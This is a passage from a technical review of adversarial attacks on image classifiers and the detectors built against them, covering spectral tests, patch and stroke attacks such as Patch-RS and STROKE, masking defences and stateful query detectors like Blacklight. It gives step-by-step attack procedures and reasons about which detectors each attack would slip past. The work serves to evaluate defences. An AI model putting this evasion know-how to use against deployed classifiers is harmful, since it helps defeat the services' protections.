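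Alterations may be easier to detect in larger images, which offer more pixels for collecting statistics. A follow-up paper, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022), found that an image-only detector missed 11% of AutoAttack images on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and 4% at 64 by 64. Detection of DeepFool and C&W images stayed close to chance at both sizes. Liu and colleagues likewise found that steganalysis did not work well on datasets with very small images.

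The perturbation budget, ε, affected detection more than image size did. In the 2021 tests on ImageNet, the image-only detector missed 0.7% of AutoAttack images when ε was 8/255, 8.7% at 4/255 and 28% at 2/255. At 2/255 its F1 score was 60, lower than if it had flagged every image.

### A spectral test of four black-box attacks

The most direct evidence on block attacks comes from Panebianco and colleagues, who tested how detectable the four attacks from their survey of human observers were. They made 150 adversarial images with each attack, using a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, twice the usual value. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate attacked images from originals by their cosine-wave spectra.

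| Attack | AUC | Attacks caught | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 91% | 99% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 47% | 100% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 26% | 80% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 1% | 3% |

Panebianco and colleagues attribute the Square Attack's trace to high frequencies from its starting noise (the stripes). This agrees with the count above, but they did not test squares without stripes, so how much the squares contribute is unclear. The squares in this test also started large, each covering 20% of the image, which would leave few edges to find.

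SimBA-DCT adds only broad waves, so its trace appears at the low end of the spectrum. Survey participants found its images the hardest to tell from the originals, yet this detector caught more SimBA-DCT images than SimBA images. A change spread over the whole picture can be too faint to see but regular enough for a classifier to learn. The survey used an ε of 0.05, so its results aren't exactly comparable with the detector's.

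ECLIPSE's score of 0.50 is less impressive than it looks. The accuracy figures imply that only about one image in eight came from an attack, so a detector could be right 87% of the time by passing every image. Against ECLIPSE, the detector did almost exactly that. Each AUC in the table also equals the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images passed, which happens when an AUC is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. Such an AUC describes the detector at only one threshold. A lower threshold might have caught some ECLIPSE images while raising more false alarms, so the test can't establish Panebianco and colleagues' conclusion that the images are indistinguishable from harmless ones.

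By the same reasoning, the other three AUCs may be too low, if anything. The classifier apparently raised no false alarms when tested on SimBA-DCT, but judging by the mixture, that test included only about 1,000 clean images, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A service where attacks are rare might need a rate of about 0.01%, as calculated in an earlier section.

It's also unclear how well the result for the Square Attack holds at smaller budgets. At ε = 0.1, the attack changes each pixel by about 25 levels, and neighbouring stripes can differ by 51. Lorenz and colleagues used a budget less than a third as large and found the attack much harder to detect. The usual ε of 0.05 lies between these budgets, so the detector's performance there probably falls between the two results. All the attacked images in Panebianco and colleagues' test also showed cats, so the classifier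 was never tested on attacked images of brick walls, printed text or window blinds.

Harmless software can also produce unusual frequencies. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) deals with programs that enlarge a picture and fill in the missing detail. These programs alter high frequencies by design, so a detector has to distinguish the detail they add from an attack. JPEG compression causes a similar problem for detectors that look for blocks, because it processes the picture in squares of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them.

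### Newer detectors

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that calculates 51 numbers for each image. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 its gradients (here, how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel), two its edges and textures, and one its distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the image has been altered. It was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the kinds of attack it had trained on and 86% to 99.6% accurate on others.

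Those attacks were FGSM, PGD, C&W and a ready-made collection called DAmageNet, none of which adds squares. But 36 of the gradient numbers form a histogram of edge directions, which might work well for detecting the Square Attack, because a square adds only horizontal and vertical edges and the stripes add only vertical ones.

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, uses a single number and no training:

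T = gradient energy / sum of squared pixel values

The gradient energy is roughly the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Corbino calculates it with mimetic operators, which are formulas for slopes on a grid that remain accurate at the image's borders. The detector flags an image if T exceeds a threshold set using clean images.

The only test used one photograph of peppers, with ε at 16/255. FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the version of the operator, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same peak height as the attacks left T within 1% of the clean value.

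Corbino did not test blocks, but the table of neighbour differences allows a rough estimate. With the simplest operator, FGSM added about three times the clean value. If FGSM's signs were close to random, blocks 32 pixels wide would add only about 8% of the clean value, while one-pixel stripes would add about 150%. The detector would detect the stripes and probably miss the blocks. The real figures could be lower for both, because Corbino converts the image to grey first, and a square that adds red and removes green partly cancels out in grey. Corbino proposes an extension that treats each channel separately, which would be better suited to detecting the Square Attack.

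A test on one photograph also can't provide a false positive rate. T must be far higher for a meadow than for a clear sky, and the difference may well be greater than the twofold increase that PGD caused. If so, a threshold low enough to detect PGD on the peppers photograph would also flag many unaltered pictures of grass.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector with mathematical guarantees. It also runs the image through a neural network, so it isn't purely a pixel detector. It first makes a second version of the image by multiplying each pixel value by a power of ten, rounding to a neighboring prime number, and dividing by the same power of ten. A secret key determines whether each value is rounded up or down. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which is rounded to 37 or 41, giving 0.37 or 0.41.

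The detector then finds the reference images nearest to the rounded image and those nearest to the network's internal description of the unrounded image. An attack should shift the internal description towards another class much more than it shifts the rounded image, so a classifier checks for this mismatch.

On CIFAR-10, the detector was 97.6% accurate for the Square Attack and at least 95% accurate for 12 of the 13 attacks in the main test. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that smooth changes produce a weaker mismatch.

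The Square Attack result may not come from images altered in squares. The paper's appendix describes the attack as adding an independent random sign to every value, the pattern that leaves the strongest trace between neighbouring pixels. If the experiments followed that description, they tested the detector on independent noise. The description could also be a loose summary of standard code that does change square blocks.

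The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. The main theorem gives a minimum gap between the mismatches for a clean image and an attacked one, but this minimum can be zero, in which case the theorem does not guarantee any gap. This minimum also depends on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes.

The role of the prime numbers is doubtful too. Kaul and colleagues say that the rounding can absorb small perturbations, but when they scale pixel values by 10,000, it can absorb a change of at most 0.0018. Adjacent levels in an ordinary image file differ by 0.0039, so the rounding can't fully absorb even the smallest change the file can store. The detector may still work well, but probably because it compares pixels with the network's description of them. Ordinary pixel values might do almost as well as primes.

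Detectors of this kind have often failed against attackers who knew about them, as Bonnet and colleagues found with steganalysis.

### Would blocks that follow edges be harder to detect?

Superpixels should be harder than squares for people to see, and arguably harder for a detector to find. Suppose a superpixel ends where a roof meets the sky, and the two differ by 60 levels. Brightening the roof by 13 levels makes the difference 47 or 73, depending on which side was brighter. SPAM counts only small differences, so it leaves out all three values. If the edge of a square falls in open sky, the same change can turn a difference of 1 into 14, which removes a small difference that SPAM would have counted.

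A frequency detector might have similar trouble, because strengthening or weakening an existing edge looks much like a change of contrast, which ordinary photo editing also produces.

Superpixels may not hide changes better than squares do. A ragged region has a longer outline than a square of the same area, so altering it changes more differences between neighboring pixels in total. A large sky may also contain several superpixels, and the borders between them have to run through smooth areas with no edge to follow.

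The available evidence suggests that gradual changes are hard to detect. When Panebianco and colleagues removed the blur from ECLIPSE, the AUC for detecting it rose from 0.50 to 0.68. Corbino's detector did not respond to a smooth wave, and Kaul and colleagues' detector did worst on blurred images. These results don't directly address superpixels, because a superpixel still has a sharp border, even if the border is in a less conspicuous place.

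Comparing the published Square Attack with the Superpixel Attack also wouldn't show whether the shape of the regions affects detection. The Superpixel Attack lacks the Square Attack's one-pixel stripes, so it would probably be harder to detect even if its regions were plain squares. A fair test would use squares and superpixels of equal area, with the same search, the same ε and no stripes, and train a separate detector on each.

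## Can a detector find the altered region when the changes are confined to it?

A detector can often find the altered region when it is a single compact patch. Some detectors do much worse with several patches, and researchers have hardly tested detectors on thin strokes or scattered pixels. The Square Attack's faint squares and stripes cover nearly the whole image, so they leave no separate region to find.

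### A limit on area

Most of the attacks described so far limit how much each pixel value may change. A patch attack instead lets the attacker change a small part of the image by any amount, even from black to white, but leaves the rest untouched. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) also assumes that the attacker can put the patch anywhere and that the defender doesn't know its size. In a 224 by 224 image, a limit of 2% of the area allows about 1,000 pixels, or a square of roughly 32 by 32.

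Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, adapted the random search of the Square Attack to this kind of budget. In their patch attack, Patch-RS, the attacker searches for both the position of a square patch and its contents:

1. Put the patch at a random position and fill it with random squares. Every colour channel is either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours.
2. In each query, either move the patch a random distance or repaint a square inside it.
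3. Keep the change if the margin loss falls.
4. Make the moves shorter and the squares smaller as the attack goes on. Near the end, change only one colour channel at a time.

With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels (0.8% of the image) and a limit of 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of images on a VGG classifier and 79.5% on a ResNet, with a median of about 430 queries on both. A white-box attack, which uses the gradient, succeeded on 98.3% and 82.2% with a patch of the same size, so the success rate on the ResNet was less than three percentage points lower without the gradient.

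Croce and colleagues also let the attacker choose individual pixels anywhere in the image. With 150 pixels on the VGG classifier, this attack succeeded on every image and took 171 queries on average, whereas Patch-RS took 2,160 with 400 pixels. The Square Attack, by contrast, needed far fewer queries when it gathered its changes into a square. Spreading the pixels over many sensitive places probably helps the individual-pixel attack because each pixel can change by any amount and so has a large effect by itself. Keeping the changes in one patch therefore helps a detector and means the attacker needs more queries. The attacker may accept the extra queries because a patch can be printed and stuck on a real object.

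### Irregular patches and strokes

In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) search over the number, shape, position and contents of the patches together. They first use differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidates and makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. They then hold the shapes fixed and refine only the contents. A separate step merges neighbouring regions into connected, irregular patches.

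*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler search and builds on earlier work on adversarial scratches, which are thin marks rather than compact patches. A stroke is a filled rectangle at any angle. In the untargeted attack at a 2% budget, it is usually 24 pixels long and 2 pixels wide.

1. Try 25 strokes with random positions, angles and colours, using one query for each. Keep the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, even if no stroke lowers it.
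2. Add more strokes in the same way until the area reaches the budget.
3. Remove one stroke, try 25 replacements, and keep the best if it improves the result. Repeat with each stroke in turn.

The attacker stops as soon as the label changes. Each stroke covers 48 pixels, so covering 2% of the image takes about 21 non-overlapping strokes and 525 queries. Replacing strokes helps most when the allowed area is small. In a test with slightly shorter strokes on ResNet-50, replacement raised the attack's success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at a nominal area of 1%, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

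The attack also works with thicker shapes. Small circles of about the same area as the strokes succeeded on 96.8% of images against ResNet-50. Against ViT-B/16, they did as well as the shorter strokes and needed fewer queries (744 on average instead of 1,067). An attacker who knew which shapes a detector tends to miss could probably switch to them with little loss in performance.

The table compares the three attacks on 500 ImageNet images, with a nominal area of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries.

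| | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 100% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Untargeted, ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 57.8% | 20.0% |
| Targeted, VGG-16 | 80.0% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| Targeted, ViT-B/16 | 70.8% | 48.2% | 17.8% |

STROKE did best in every row except targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where IMPACT led by almost 15 points. Some of STROKE's leads on untargeted attacks are tiny, and on ViT-B/16 it beat IMPACT by a single image.

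STROKE may also have changed more than 2% of the area of the hardest images. It stops adding strokes when the average area covered across all images reaches the 2% budget, including images whose labels have already changed. Suppose half the images change label when strokes cover 0.5% of their area. The other half can then reach 3.5% on average before the overall average reaches 2%, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stops them first. The paper's tables don't give the area covered in individual images. IMPACT and Patch-RS limit the area changed in each image, so STROKE's two-point lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50 could come from this difference.

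Gupta and colleagues took the IMPACT and Patch-RS figures from the IMPACT paper. They also ran all three attacks on ResNet-50 and got similar success rates of 98.4% for STROKE, 95.8% for IMPACT and 92.4% for Patch-RS. STROKE averaged 796 queries, IMPACT 839 and Patch-RS 1,557, with each failure counted as 10,000. Leaving out the failures gives roughly 650 queries per success for STROKE, 440 for IMPACT and 860 for Patch-RS, so STROKE averaged fewer queries than IMPACT only because it failed less often. STROKE's clearest advantage is its computing time of 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 22.5 for IMPACT.

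Training a classifier to resist small changes across the whole image didn't protect it from strokes. STROKE succeeded on every image against two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, using an average of 243 queries on one and 381 on the other, both fewer than on the ordinary version.

### Looking for strong gradients

A patch usually contains many sharp colour changes packed close together. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) looks for them in four steps. A "gradient" is how sharply the picture changes from one pixel to the next.

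1. Measure the gradient at every pixel, and rescale the results so that the strongest in the image is 1 and the weakest is 0.
2. Cut the image into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels.
3. Keep the windows with an average gradient above 0.1, and set the gradient to zero everywhere else.
4. Darken each pixel in proportion to its remaining gradient. At the strongest setting, pixels with a gradient above about 0.43 turn black.

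The defence was tested on Inception v3 with white-box patches near the edge of the image. A patch covering 2% of the image reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and the defence raised it to 70.9%. With a 4% patch, accuracy was 0.8% without the defence and 69.4% with it.

The method repairs images without flagging them as attacked, so its false positives show up as classification errors on clean images. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%, presumably because it also darkens harmless texture.

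When Naseer and colleagues let the attacker take the defence into account, the attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% on an undefended classifier. However, *SuperPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Chiang and colleagues showing that white-box attackers can get around this defence.

### Looking for unusual entropy

Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in a window are. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has brightness level i, the entropy in bits is

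H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A window's entropy ranges from 0, when all its pixels have the same brightness, to 8, when all 256 brightness levels are equally common. White-box patches often look like coloured noise and have high entropy.

Jedi, a defence from 2023, measures the entropy in a sliding window and keeps the areas above a threshold based partly on the image and partly on statistics from clean images. It discards small, scattered areas and uses a neural network to turn the rest into a mask shaped like a patch. It then hides the masked area and classifies the image again. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) used Jedi as a detector by raising an alarm whenever the second label differed from the first. Jedi correctly identified 89% of images as clean or attacked in a test on ImageNet with roughly equal numbers of clean images and successful single-patch attacks.

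Those patches came from a white-box attack that optimised the pixel values directly. A Patch-RS patch has at most eight colours, so its entropy can't exceed 3 bits, and an area of grass or gravel in a photograph may well have more. Jedi could therefore miss the patch, or even mark the grass instead. There seems to be no published test of this.

*PatchBlock* (2026) looks for regions with unusually high mutual information, a related statistic that measures how much one set of values reveals about another. It treats those regions as outliers and simplifies their contents before the classifier sees the image. In the best case, this recovered 77% accuracy under strong patch attacks, with little loss on clean images. The method needs little enough computation to run on small devices, but it depends on the patch being statistically different from the rest of the image.

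### Training a network to find patches

A defender can also train a network on examples of patches. In Segment and Complete, a segmentation network labels each pixel as altered or unaltered. *DisPatch* (2025) describes the next step as completing the shape of the marked region, which fills gaps in the labelling before the defence removes the patch. A similar method, PatchZero, paints over the marked pixels with the average colour of their surroundings.

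NAPGuard draws boxes around patches instead of labelling pixels. It is an ordinary object detector trained to recognise only patches, and it filters out some of the image's natural detail before searching. In the same ImageNet test as Jedi, it was right about only 70% of images. Byrd Victorica and colleagues did not test a segmentation network.

Training lets the detector learn traces that nobody has described, but it also makes the detector depend on the patches in its training set. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) argues that a lack of patch datasets for comparing detectors is slowing the development of defences. Completing the shape could also make the result worse if the network is biased towards compact regions and the attacker draws thin lines.

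### Hiding parts of the image

The methods above depend on what a patch looks like. A defender can instead hide one part of the image after another and see whether the label changes. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this idea to recover the correct label:

1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.
2. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
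3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn.
4. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, return it. Otherwise discard it and try the next minority label.
5. If none of them passes, return the majority label.

The third and fourth steps assume that a mask covering the patch leaves a clean image, and that hiding another part of a clean image rarely changes its label. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and the label will probably change.

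If the patch is 32 pixels wide and the image is 224 pixels wide, masks 64 pixels wide, placed at most 33 pixels apart, will cover the patch at any position. That takes six rows of six masks, each hiding about 8% of the image, so the first round needs 36 classifications.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate on clean images. For 62.1% of images, it provably returns the correct label whatever a square patch covering 2% of the image contains and wherever the attacker puts it, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. None of the detectors based on a patch's appearance offers such a guarantee, but it holds only if one of PatchCleanser's masks covers the whole patch.

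Other methods choose which parts of the image to hide instead of trying every position. Themis finds areas of dense activity in the classifier's first layer, hides each one, and flags the image if the label changes. *Jujutsu* (2021) finds the suspicious region with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer. It caught over 97% of attacked images and flagged 0.67% of clean ones.

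### More than one patch

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested attacks that use several patches and designed a detector, SpaNN, to handle them. SpaNN adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer to make one map of activity. For each of 20 thresholds, it marks the points on the map that exceed the threshold and groups adjacent ones into clusters. It then records the number of marked points, the number of clusters and two measures of how spread out the clusters are. A small neural network uses the resulting 80 numbers to decide whether the image contains a patch. SpaNN doesn't rely on a single threshold or require the number of patches as an input.

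The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with about half the images clean. The last column covers images where the patch failed to fool the classifier.

| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches | One patch, failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 49.8% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% | 69.0% |

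Themis was the best detector for one patch but not much better than guessing for four. It hides one candidate area at a time, so the remaining patches can keep the label wrong. NAPGuard improved with more patches, probably because it only has to find one of them. The number of patches barely affected SpaNN, although it was trained only on single patches.

The last column is especially relevant to black-box attacks, because every query before the final success is a failed attack. Jedi and Themis hide the patch and check whether the label changes, but if the patch hasn't changed the label yet, hiding it usually makes no difference. Detectors that examine the patch itself, like SpaNN, could raise an alarm hundreds of queries earlier.

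SpaNN's false alarms are still a problem. If its errors on single patches were split evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, it would wrongly flag 3.3% of clean images.

The test also made each extra patch as large as the first. Four patches of 32 by 32 pixels cover 8% of the image, so the attacker had four times the area as well as four locations. An attacker limited to 2% in total would have to shrink the four patches to about 16 by 16 pixels each, and those might be harder for SpaNN to detect.

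Spreading the changes further can defeat masking altogether. DorPatch, an attack that divides its changes among many small regions, also trains them to keep working when part of the image is hidden. According to Khalili and colleagues, PatchCleanser classified none of the DorPatch images correctly, and it can certify the wrong label as safe. Its proof applies only to patches that one mask can cover, so these failures don't contradict it. Croce and colleagues had high success rates with a frame only two pixels wide around the edge of the image, which also falls outside the proof because no small mask can cover it.

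Khalili and colleagues' own defence, SuperPure, looks for individual altered pixels instead of regions. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, enlarges it again with a network trained on natural photographs, and hides every pixel that differs too much from the original. It repeats this until it finds few new pixels to hide, then enlarges and shrinks the image once more to remove fainter changes. SuperPure recovered the correct label for 58% of images attacked with DorPatch. It was also nearly ten percentage points more accurate on clean images than earlier defences.

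### Strokes and scattered pixels

Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE against only one patch defence, PatchGuard, which uses a classifier in which each internal feature sees only a small part of the image, so that a patch can affect few of them. Against PatchGuard, STROKE succeeded on 55.2% of images and averaged 4,817 queries, compared with 98.4% and 796 queries on the ordinary ResNet-50. But PatchGuard ran on a different classifier, and there is no result for that classifier without the defence, so it's unclear how much of the difference PatchGuard caused. PatchGuard also doesn't report where the strokes are. There seems to be no published test of STROKE against any of the methods above that locate a region.

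A rough calculation suggests strokes would be a borderline case for Local Gradients Smoothing. A stroke that crosses a 15 by 15 window has two long edges, which produce about 30 strong gradients among 225 pixels. If these gradients are as strong as the strongest in the image, the window's average is 0.13, above the threshold of 0.1. If they are less than three quarters as strong, the average falls below 0.1 unless the image's own texture raises it. A single altered pixel adds only about 0.01. If 150 altered pixels were scattered over the image, most windows would contain at most one, and the method would miss them.

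Entropy is probably an even weaker clue. A stroke has one colour, so it adds only one new value to the window, and Jedi is designed to discard small, scattered areas.

The strokes would also be hard to remove by masking. If 21 strokes are spread evenly over the image, a mask that hides 8% of it covers fewer than two of them. But the attacker stops at the first success, when the wrong label may score only slightly higher than the correct one, so hiding one useful stroke could change the label back. The label would then differ between masks, and the defender could raise an alarm without knowing where the other strokes are. An attacker could prevent this by searching until the wrong label persists under masking, but that would take more queries.

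SuperPure seems best suited to strokes. Shrinking the image by a factor of four mixes a two-pixel-wide stroke with its surroundings and roughly halves its contrast. Once the image is enlarged again, a white stroke on a black background would differ from the original by about half the full range of pixel values, unless the enlarging network restored the line. The method might also hide harmless details of the same width, such as whiskers, overhead wires and small print.

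SpaNN might work too, since the active points in a line cluster differently from those in most photographs, but it would probably need training on strokes first.

When Gupta and colleagues photographed their attacked images with a phone, STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, while IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. Thin strokes may lose more detail in the camera than solid patches do. An attacker who wants to place the changes on a real object therefore has a reason to use compact shapes, even though detectors find them more easily.

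### Faint squares over the whole image

According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), researchers had tested earlier defences against physical attacks only on patches. No published test seems to apply Local Gradients Smoothing, Jedi, a patch segmentation network or PatchCleanser to the Square Attack, but the way they work gives some idea of how they would perform against it.

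At ε = 0.05, the Square Attack's stripes change half of the horizontal differences between neighbouring pixels by 26 levels, which averages 13 levels over all of them. Local Gradients Smoothing compares each window with the strongest gradient in the picture. If that gradient is more than 130 levels, the stripes by themselves stay below the threshold. In a picture with only soft edges, the stripes could exceed the threshold, but they would do so nearly everywhere, and the defence would darken most of the image.

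Entropy can't detect a faint square that covers the whole window. Adding 13 to every pixel shifts the brightness levels but doesn't change how many pixels share each one, so the entropy stays the same. The stripes can raise the entropy of each colour channel by up to one bit, because they split every level into two. They do this across the whole image, so no area stands out.

A segmentation network could learn to recognise the squares, but locating them would be of little use because the Square Attack changes 99% of the pixels. A defence that removed every changed pixel would leave almost nothing to classify.

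The Saliency Attack may be even harder for these methods, because it changes only about 3% of the pixels and keeps each change within ε. The altered region has less contrast than a patch and covers less of the image than the Square Attack's stripes.

Masking is more promising for detecting that an image has been attacked, because it doesn't depend on the changes being strong or close together. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes sliding a mask over the image and measuring how uncertain the classifier becomes, based on the observation that hiding part of an image disturbs the classifier more if the image is adversarial. This should work well against the Square Attack, which stops as soon as the wrong label is ahead. PatchCleanser's first round of masks might also reveal the attack through conflicting predictions, but its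 second round would be unlikely to recover the correct label, since every masked image would still contain most of the perturbation.

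## Can the attack be detected from its sequence of queries?

The attack can usually be detected from its sequence of queries, often within a few queries, if the service keeps some record of earlier images. An attacker who searches by querying has to submit many near-copies of one picture, and a stateful detector finds these by comparing each new query with earlier ones. The main difficulty is that honest customers also send near-copies, such as successive frames from a camera.

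### What the attacker leaves in the log

Each query in the Square Attack is the best image so far with one new square added. If the attacker rejects that square, the next query is the same image with a different square, so the two queries differ in two squares. If the attacker accepts it, they differ in only one. The first squares each cover 5% of the picture, so at least 90% of the pixels in two consecutive queries are identical. This pattern is present from the second query, whereas the median successful attack on ResNet-50 takes 11 queries.

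Attacks that add noise to the whole picture also submit near-copies, though every pixel differs slightly. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average l2 distance between consecutive queries in eight attacks was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two harmless images.

### Comparing learned encodings

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this approach. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account and checks a new image in three steps:

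1. Turn the image into a list of 256 numbers with a small neural network, the encoder.
2. Measure the l2 distance from this list to the lists for the account's earlier images, and average the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its history.

The encoder learns from pairs of pictures. If one is a slightly shifted, rotated or brightened copy of the other, the training loss is the squared distance between their encodings. Otherwise, the loss is 10 minus the squared distance, or zero if the distance is greater than √10. Similar pictures therefore end up with encodings that are close together, even if a small shift has changed nearly every pixel value. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they arrived in random order.

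Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested two targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the random-noise attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries, which is close to the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier images and starts again after each alarm. They count how many accounts an attacker uses up, one per alarm, so one adversarial example from the Boundary Attack would take about 288 accounts.

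Stateful Detection is too slow to stop the most efficient block attacks. When Li, Shan and colleagues ran the Parsimonious attack against it on CIFAR-10, the first alarm came after 53 queries on average. Most Square Attacks on ResNet-50 would finish before the detector's history held 50 images. An attacker who opened a new account after each ban still succeeded with the Parsimonious attack on 88% of images, the same share as without the detector.

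### Hashing windows of pixels

Blacklight puts the queries from all accounts into one database and compares them by hashing. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. Identical inputs always give the same string, but even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. A hash of the whole image would therefore find only exact copies, so Blacklight hashes many short pieces of it:

1. Add a secret random number to each pixel value, wrapping around at 255, and round the result down to a multiple of 50. This removes most tiny changes.
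2. Write out the values in one long line, row after row, and slide a window along it one value at a time. For ImageNet pictures, the window holds 50 values.
3. Hash the contents of every window and keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag the image if it has more than 25 of these hashes in common with any earlier image.

Keeping the highest hashes amounts to taking a random sample of windows, but two images that share most of their windows will keep mostly the same sample.

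With these settings, changing one 50 by 50 square leaves most of the windows in a 224 by 224 colour image intact. The image has 150,528 values, and so 150,528 − 50 + 1 = 150,479 windows. If the three colour values of each pixel are next to each other in the line, one row of the square occupies 150 consecutive values, and a window that overlaps them can start in 150 + 49 = 199 places. Over 50 rows, the square touches 50 × 199 = 9,950 windows and leaves 140,529, or 93%, untouched.

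The database also contains the attacker's best image so far, which differs from the new query only in that one square. About 46 of the 50 hashes should therefore match, far more than the 26 needed for an alarm. On ImageNet, the Parsimonious attack starts with 32-pixel blocks in one colour channel, each of which overlaps only 4,576 windows, about 3% of the total.

The Square Attack's first query adds stripes that shift nearly every pixel value by about 13 levels. At least a quarter of the values are then different after rounding, so the hash changes for almost every window of 50 values. Blacklight would therefore probably not match this query to the original photograph, even if someone had already submitted it. It should match the second query to the first.

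### How Blacklight performed

In an early version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) reported that Blacklight detected most attacks after 2 to 6 queries. In the published version, which covers eight attacks, the average was 2 to 8 queries for every attack except the Boundary Attack. The table shows results for five of the eight, all targeted attacks on ImageNet. HopSkipJump is a faster relative of the Boundary Attack that estimates a gradient.

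| Attack | Average queries before detection | Share of its queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 2 | 99.6% |
| Random noise, with scores | 2 | 99.4% |
| Random noise, labels only | 2 | 98.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 7 | 98.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 42 | 95.1% |

The Boundary Attack takes longer to detect because the attacker starts from an image of another class and moves slowly toward the original. The Parsimonious attack, the only one of the eight that changes blocks of pixels, is among the quickest to detect, as expected from the window count.

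Blacklight rejects the queries it flags but does not ban the account that sent them. Under this rule, no attack in the test succeeded within 100,000 queries. A false alarm also does less harm than it would with a ban, because an honest customer loses only one answer.

Blacklight also detected every run of a version of Sparse-RS that searches for one patch that works on many pictures. This is unsurprising because a small patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

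Blacklight rarely raised false alarms on ordinary photographs, flagging 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues also collected 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, such as "teapot" and "daisy". The false alarm rate again averaged 0.37% and was highest for "snail", at 1.01%.

### Linking queries into a graph

Blacklight raises an alarm over any single close match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, use the connections among many queries instead. They take their hashes from PIHA, a detector from 2023. PIHA blurs the image and records the texture around each pixel before hashing, which makes its hashes less sensitive to small changes than Blacklight's. The new detector then builds a graph:

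1. Find the earlier image that has the most hashes in common with the new one. Their similarity is the share of hashes that match.
2. Link the two images, unless their similarity is below a threshold set using harmless images.
3. Add up the similarities of all the links in each connected group.
4. Use a statistical test to pick out groups with an unusually high total.
5. Pass the larger groups, with more than 15 queries, to a neural network trained to distinguish attacks by the shape of the graph.

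Adding up the similarities instead of averaging them helps to detect long attacks. Twenty links with a similarity of 0.4 each add up to 8, while a pair of identical holiday photographs can score at most 1.

A block attack should produce an easily recognisable star of linked queries. Each rejected query differs from the best image so far in one block and from the other rejected queries in two, so it usually links to the best image. When the attacker accepts a change, a new star begins to form around the accepted image. Harmless queries mostly stay unlinked or form small, irregular groups.

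Li, Zhang and colleagues tested all three detectors against the l2 version of the Square Attack, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. These are the ImageNet results.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Alarms that were real | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Harmless queries flagged | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Average queries before detection | 2.0 | 2.0 | 17.8 |

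The graph produces fewer false alarms but takes almost nine times as many queries to detect the attack. Across six attacks and four datasets, the new detector flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of harmless ones. If one query in 10,000 came from an attack, only about a fifth of the flagged queries would be attack queries.

The older detectors did much worse on some other attacks. Blacklight flagged only 3% of queries from an untargeted Boundary Attack on ImageNet, while its developers reported 95% for the targeted version. The two groups' results do agree for attacks that change blocks.

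### The angle between successive changes

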